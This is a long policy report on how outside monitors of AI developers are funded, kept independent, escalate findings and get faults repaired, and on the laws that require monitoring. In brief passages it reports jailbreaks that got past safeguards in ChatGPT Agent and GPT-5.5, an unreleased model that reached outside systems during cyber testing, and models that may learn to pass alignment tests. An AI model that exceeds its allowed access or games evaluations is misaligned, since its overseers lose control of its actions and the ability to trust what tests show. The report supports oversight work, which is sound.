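Facebook's privacy assessments resemble AI monitoring more closely, because an outside firm did the checking. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, Facebook had to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable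 assurance.

Facebook learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The developer had collected data on as many as 87 million people. PwC, Facebook's outside assessor, may not have been dishonest. The format of the assessments let assessors rely heavily on what managers told them about the company's controls, so an assessor could do the job as specified and still miss a scandal that its client knew about.

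When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for the company's assessors. The FTC must now approve the assessor, who must gather evidence and test samples independently and can't rely primarily on managers' assertions. An agreement for monitoring a chatbot could also bar the monitor from relying primarily on such assertions, including the developer's summary of the complaints it receives.

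### Who pays AI's monitors?

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consultancy with which it does a great deal of business, would evaluate and attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work.

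Accenture also makes money from Claude. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its models, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer. If Faculty's evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe for hospitals, they would be undermining colleagues at Accenture who might be selling it to hospitals at the same time.

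Unlike the research nonprofits, Accenture sees how large companies use AI in practice, which would be valuable to a monitor of released products. It is also too big to need Anthropic's money. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion, that would be about 1.4% of one year's revenue.

Getting only a small share of its revenue from a developer protects a monitor's independence less than it seems to. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was one of the firm's most important clients, and the partners who approved its accounts had a lot to lose by offending it. Whether Faculty's managers will be in a similar position depends on how Accenture rewards them.

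The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. Anthropic published looser criteria a month later. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially, and a firm of Accenture's size could meet both conditions.

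Anthropic acknowledges the problem. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly for now but thinks the money should come from a pool or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet.

The other evaluators have made different choices:

- Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.
- METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars.
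- Apollo Research asks for payment at market rates, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it.

The Gujarat experiment partly supports Apollo's position. Auditors there had been working for less than an honest audit cost, and the new system paid them properly. An evaluator that takes no money from developers has to find funding elsewhere or do less. METR has found other funding, with about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its August 2026 update. That makes it far less dependent on any one developer's goodwill than a firm that relies on developers' contracts.

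A monitor's donors can also have a financial interest in the developer. Gyges points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, had financed that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. A donor with Anthropic shares would benefit financially from a reassuring report, although someone who gives millions to AI safety may be just as keen to hear bad news.

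Transluce refuses payment, which removes one incentive to soften its findings. It still has another, because it will be deciding how critical its first report should be at about the time it is negotiating the terms of the follow-up planned for early 2027.

### A small field

Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient.

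These ties show that capture is possible, not that it has happened. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and Gyges credits it with candour for disclosing its social ties. Still, evaluators and developers who have discussed the same risks for years may share an outlook that leads them to overlook the same things without noticing. For example, they might investigate sabotage by a model in depth but never think to ask about a teenager who talks to it until three every morning.

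Few people outside the developers have the skills for this work, which makes every remedy harder. Suppose five developers each hosted six evaluators, the number Anthropic hosts, and no evaluator could stay longer than two years. Filling those 30 places would take about 15 new people a year. METR has about 35 employees, and many of them do other jobs. A ban on hiring anyone with friends at a frontier company might rule out almost every candidate.

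Monitoring released products could ease this shortage because much of the work needs skills other than AI expertise. A pharmacist can judge an answer about a child's dose, and she is less likely than an AI specialist to know the engineer who trained the model. People from outside the field could decide whether there was a fault, though the monitor would need AI specialists to trace its cause.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

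Monitors inside a company depend on employees speaking to them honestly, so supporters of embedded evaluation were worried when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He had been METR's technical contact and said that talking to it was his job.

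OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's explanation in similar terms. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

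The public accounts connect only Korbak's dismissal directly to METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that admits evaluators has good reason to enforce its rules on confidential information, and one of the three could have broken those rules while trying to help. But if OpenAI was still writing its rules on contact with outsiders, as the researchers say, at least some of them were less clear than "clear policies" suggests.

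The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to METR, whichever account is correct. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. The evaluators would then depend more on official documents, even if nobody had reduced their access. The three researchers say communications about their dismissals have already made people less willing to speak freely.

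The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation for evaluators and for candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Its requests, which the signatories describe as an incomplete list, do not include protection for the staff. A developer could fill that gap by publishing a list of subjects that employees may discuss without permission, before any evaluator arrives. For a released chatbot, these could include known faults, complaints, and the dates of changes. An employee who kept to the published subjects would have a clear defence.

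### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks six remedies by the strength of the evidence that they make monitors more honest.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Use by AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat checks by a second organisation | The Gujarat experiment, and inspections of company auditors | Not part of the announced agreements |
| Assignment by a third party | The Gujarat experiment, as part of the package | None; developers choose |
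| Pooled funding | The Gujarat experiment, as part of the package | None, though Anthropic favours it |
| Rotation | Comparisons of factory audits; mixed experience elsewhere | METR's stay at Anthropic has no end date |
| Cooling-off periods | Indirect evidence from credit ratings | Proposed |
| Published conditions of work | Little evidence on their own | Transluce, METR and SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1 |

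Repeat checks come first because evidence from outside Gujarat also supports them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. An American board inspects such auditors, but some countries kept its inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. This fits what happened in Gujarat, although the study was not an experiment.

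For a chatbot, a second organisation could reread some of the answers the monitor had judged. Honest experts will disagree about difficult cases, so the second organisation should look at which team was more lenient each time they disagreed. Suppose they disagree about 25 answers. If neither team favours the developer, each should be more lenient on about half of them, and the monitor would be more lenient on 20 or more only about one time in 500.

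If a third party assigned evaluators, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with future contracts or end a harsh one's access by replacing it. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine industries and classify auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient because they hope to be chosen again. They expect publicly appointed auditors to compete on quality, but warn that many of these also have conflicts of interest, for instance from consulting work. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations of AI, which could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

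Random assignment works best when there are many auditors, as there were in Gujarat. It would achieve less with only a handful of capable AI evaluators, but a third party could still decide which evaluator went to which developer. It could also take over the veto that Transluce's agreement gives OpenAI over individual staff. OpenAI can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company might find a way to use them to exclude a critic it disliked.

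Pooled funding looks affordable. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised from all its donors in six months. If developers paid a fixed levy into a fund they did not control, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its income. Deciding who would run the fund is harder, since a board full of developers' executives would bring back the original conflict of interest.

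The evidence for rotation is weaker. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had audited before. After allowing for many other differences, the researchers attribute much of the effect to familiarity, although the factories might also have improved between visits. In Gujarat, however, a three-year rotation limit had not prevented dishonest auditing.

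The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two full-time inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them on after at most seven years. The limit is long because an inspector needs time to learn a complicated plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors stationed there had known of warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but had not recognised what they meant. Less experienced inspectors might have done no better. An AI developer's systems change much faster than a reactor, so a limit of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, with departures staggered so that somebody always knows the history.

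Cooling-off periods are meant to keep evaluators from favouring a developer they hope to work for. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated had given those companies inflated ratings before they left. This shows that the temptation is real, but not that a one-year wait would remove it. A wait may also deter people from becoming evaluators, because they couldn't move straight to a developer afterwards.

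Published conditions of work come last because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if they guessed too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

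AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, goes beyond disclosure by setting minimum conditions for an evaluator's work. The Forum's letter cites it as an early example of turning demands for independence into standard terms. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work at OpenAI. These accounts will let readers check who approved the staff, who paid for the work and what the developer removed, though they won't make an evaluator more willing to criticise the developer.

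## What happens when a monitor finds something wrong?

Under the agreements announced in 2026, an outside monitor can tell the developer, and often the public, about a fault, but it can't make the developer fix it. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The main laws on monitoring after release require developers to monitor themselves or hire an auditor once a year, so none would put a permanent outside monitor inside the company.

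### Taking a finding upwards

Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about medicines each day, and an embedded monitor confirms that Monday's update raised the number of wrong answers from 50 to 100 a day. Every day without a fix then means 50 extra wrong answers.

The monitor would start with the engineer responsible for the update, who can often act faster than anyone else. During its pilot at Anthropic in March, METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. But the bug affected the monitoring of internal agents, and nobody had a commercial reason to keep it. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. An engineer may think the monitor is mistaken, or may lack the authority to withdraw an update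 that the company has just advertised.

Charnock and colleagues therefore want every finding to go to a named senior employee as well, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. The team that caused the fault could then no longer quietly leave it unfixed. However, this officer also works for the company, and may want to play the finding down or be unable to overrule colleagues who would lose money if the system were withdrawn. At OpenAI, the company's leadership has the final say among managers. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it can approve or reject safeguards recommended by an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

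If managers do nothing, the monitor can turn to the board or another oversight body. Transluce has published the clearest route for doing this. Its disagreements with OpenAI go first to a contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. But this route is for disputes about access, redactions and other working conditions. The published terms don't specify what must happen if Transluce thinks a model is dangerous and OpenAI disagrees.

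The committee does have real power. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to the critics' campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Delaware's terms also let the committee demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.

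It is less certain that the committee would use this power against a popular product. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical campaign page, reports that nine of the 11 directors on the Foundation's board also sit on the for-profit company's board. That company would lose money if the committee acted.

Boards can also be slow. In *Update on safety and security practices*, from the time of its o1 model, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on monitoring after release. If those reports came quarterly, a fault that began on a random day would wait about 45 days on average to be reported, and the chatbot would give 2,250 extra wrong answers in that time. An agreement could instead allow the engineer one day, the senior employee two more and the committee four more. Even if they all used their full time, the chatbot would give only 350 extra wrong answers. Charnock and colleagues leave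 open which findings should trigger each step. For medicine doses, the two sides could agree on a trigger in advance, such as a confirmed doubling of the error rate.

The monitor's next option is to tell the public, which puts pressure on the developer but doesn't force it to act. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could use the description. When the system gives wrong doses, secrecy mostly harms users, since a parent who knows about the fault can ring a pharmacist. The monitor could publish a short warning immediately and the technical details later.

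Charnock and colleagues would have the evaluator report to government only in exceptional cases, such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety. The agreement would name the authority in advance, and the evaluator would send it a largely unredacted report. They concede that this may be hard to arrange while developers take part voluntarily, because a company may not invite in an evaluator who can report it to government. Transluce's published process for reporting problems goes no further than the committee.

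A government can compel action only where the law gives it the power. The European Commission has such powers over general-purpose models. An American federal official would have to rely on general laws, such as those on consumer protection, or on persuasion.

If every other route failed, an individual evaluator could become a whistleblower. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to exempt whistleblowing from confidentiality and to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. Without those protections, the monitor might have to risk her career to give a warning about children's medicines.

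### Ways to repair a released product

A developer that accepts the finding has several ways to respond. The speeds below are rough and assume the developer runs the product on its own servers.

| Response | Speed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | Can alter answers on unrelated subjects |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Restores the old version's faults and removes later improvements |
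| Add or tighten a filter | Hours to days | Blocks some good answers |
| Narrow an agent's permissions | Hours to days | Stops the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks |
| Switch off one feature | Minutes to hours | Sends users elsewhere, perhaps to something worse |
| Suspend the whole product | Minutes to hours | Disrupts everyone, including hospitals that rely on it |

In the example, a rollback would cut the wrong answers from 100 a day to 50. Suppose the developer instead keeps the new version and adds a filter that catches 90% of wrong answers about medicines but also blocks 5% of correct ones:

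wrong answers stopped: 100 × 0.9 = 90

correct answers blocked: 99,900 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

The filter leaves 10 wrong answers a day, but it blocks about 55 correct answers for each wrong one it stops. Switching off all answers about medicines would stop all 100 wrong ones but also block 99,900 correct ones. Some parents left without an answer would ring a pharmacist, and others would guess. The best choice depends on how serious the errors are. If they could kill a child, the developer should probably switch off dose answers at once, then restore them after testing a filter.

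A rollback can also bring back an unrelated danger. OpenAI estimated that one of its 2025 updates had greatly reduced poor answers to people in distress. If the same update had introduced a dosing fault, restoring the previous version would have fixed that fault but made the chatbot worse for people in a crisis. The monitor's earlier measurements could help by showing what each version did well and badly.

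A targeted repair may be enough to fix a security flaw. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within about one business day. Unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training would usually take longer to remove, because no single line of code causes it.

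If an agent accesses systems it shouldn't, narrowing its permissions is a suitable response. eWeek reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These measures delayed OpenAI's own research, but similar limits on a released agent would affect customers, because the agent might no longer be able to open the websites they bought it to use.

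Someone also has to check the repair. The UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" in GPT-5.5, a way around the model's safeguards on dangerous cyber requests, but couldn't properly verify the repair. Transformer reports that the institute's experts had needed six hours to find the jailbreak. A monitor still working inside the developer could repeat the attack on the repaired product the next morning.

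None of these responses works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights. A downloaded copy can run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off or force an update. Filters and standing instructions are usually separate from the weights, so whoever runs the model can remove them. They can also weaken the model's built-in refusals by training it further.

The developer can still warn users and ask large hosting companies to replace the faulty model with a corrected one. Those steps may protect most ordinary customers, because many use open-weight models through these hosts.

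### What the law requires after release

The laws and bills differ in who does the monitoring and how often.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Work after release | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Continuous | The provider itself |
| EU code of practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Continuous monitoring, with some outside evaluation | Mostly the developer |
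| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Annual audit | An auditor the developer hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Verification of safety frameworks | Licensed private organisations |

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to drug surveillance. The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Under the later dates set in 2026, this duty will apply first to systems for uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. Eight months later it will extend to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If a high-risk system proves dangerous, a national authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

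Article 72 requires continuous monitoring, but the monitor doesn't have to be an outside organisation. Like the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, the article usually won't cover a general-purpose chatbot. It could cover a hospital's system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, even if that system uses the same model as a chatbot that isn't covered.

Developers who sign the code of practice agree to keep gathering evidence after release, for example from user feedback, incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, but this is much less than access to the public's conversations with those models.

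The code also focuses on the largest dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to satisfy both the code and California's law, lists cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control among its main risk categories. Wrong medicine doses don't clearly fit any of these. A developer could probably follow the code without measuring how often its chatbot gets a dose wrong.

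The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An embedded monitor's report could give the Commission a reason to use these powers, if the monitor's agreement with the developer allowed it to send the Commission the report.

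Under Illinois's SB 315, an auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. This could expose a developer that ignores its own rules. But an annual auditor would usually learn of a five-day fault in a chatbot months later, if at all. California's SB 53 requires reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, quarterly by default, but the developer assesses the risk itself.

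The FRONTIER Act would go further and create licensed "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model. The bill had support from both parties in August, but in September Leicht doubted that Congress would pass anything in time. He also says that a few states, including California, have adopted the verification approach. The federal bill is also about catastrophic risk, so it might do little for the parents asking about doses.

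### Who should do the monitoring?

*Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) describes the argument that proposals for outside auditors have set off in the United States. Governments could send their own inspectors, license private organisations, or let developers choose voluntary partners.

A company can't dismiss government inspectors, and a law can give their orders force. Leicht's main objection to using them is that Washington has too few people who could do the job. He adds that the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department are competing to run AI policy. If one of them built a team of inspectors and another won, the team might be left with nothing to do. He also expects engineers to be wary, and thinks a company's chat channel would go quiet if government staff joined it.

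The objection that government monitors lack expertise is weaker for released products than for the training of new models. CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and governments already employ people who can judge medicine doses. The worry that engineers will stay silent around government monitors is harder to answer, although the firings at OpenAI suggest that employees may also be careful around private evaluators.

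Licensed private organisations could hire faster than a government and, unlike voluntary partners, would have official standing. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They hope licensing would create a profession of engineers and auditors outside the developers, and eventually an insurance market, by giving insurers the trusted outside evidence about catastrophic AI risks that they now lack. As a comparison, they say Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The comparison is awkward because Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's checking on the 737 MAX.

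Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that an auditor needs a clear claim to check and a settled method of checking it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. A licence could therefore give official weight to one group's opinion. Many faults in released products are easier to check. Pharmacists can say what dose a four-year-old should get, so a licensing scheme could begin with dosing errors and similar faults while research on the harder questions continues.

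Licensing also doesn't settle who picks the monitor. If developers could choose among several licensed organisations, they could look for a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could.

Voluntary partners have the advantage of already being in place. METR can access Anthropic's internal tools today, whereas a new inspectorate would need a law, a budget and staff. But the developer writes much of the agreement and can end it, and the researchers who criticised OpenAI's pilots had no way to hold the company to its September promise.

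Leicht proposes a compromise in which the US government would ask developers to admit private evaluators. The government would then act on their findings. At first, if an evaluator reported something alarming, a White House official could phone the company's chief executive. Leicht thinks companies would comply because they don't want to find out what happens if they refuse. He would prefer a law and admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional". The arrangement would also leave the public's protection to the judgement of whoever was in office.

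Leicht's underlying idea is still good for released products, because one organisation can find a fault and another can order the repair. Private monitors could read the conversations and investigate complaints. A public authority could choose the monitors, receive their urgent findings, and order a rollback if the developer refused. That authority would need far fewer staff than a full inspectorate, though Leicht accepts that it would need some to watch for capture among the evaluators.

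### When the monitor has no authority

A monitor that cannot force a repair could leave some users worse off than they would be with no monitor. Suppose a hospital chooses the chatbot partly because an independent organisation works inside the developer. In June the monitor reports the dosing fault to the developer, which decides to wait until its next major release in September to fix it. The monitor's quarterly report isn't due until then either. Over those 90 days the chatbot gives 4,500 extra wrong answers, some to nurses who would have double-checked the answers if the product had no monitor.

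A report can mislead without anyone lying. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing only that a review took place could create "a false sense of security". They also expect pressure to leave near misses out of short summaries because nobody was hurt. More information alone may not help. Before the crash near Reagan airport, the regulator already held records of thousands of close encounters between aircraft.

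Publishing the monitor's unresolved findings would make such delays visible. Charnock and colleagues want each quarterly report to list recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish its own plan and timetable and explain anything it refused to do. A quarter is too long to wait for news of a dangerous fault in a chatbot, so a product monitor could update a public list every week. The entry for the dosing fault might give only the date, the type of error and whether the developer had fixed it, which would reveal no trade secrets.

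The agreement could also specify what happens if the developer does nothing. For example, dose answers could go offline 24 hours after the monitor confirms that errors have doubled, unless a named executive signs a public statement explaining why they should stay online. The developer would keep the final decision, but it could no longer let the fault continue by not responding.

If the developer broke such a promise, the monitor could resign and say why. That would warn the hospital, but the monitor would no longer be able to observe the fault. A chatbot would also keep answering questions after its monitor left, whereas an American slaughterhouse has to stop production when its federal inspector leaves, because the law forbids slaughter for human food without one present.
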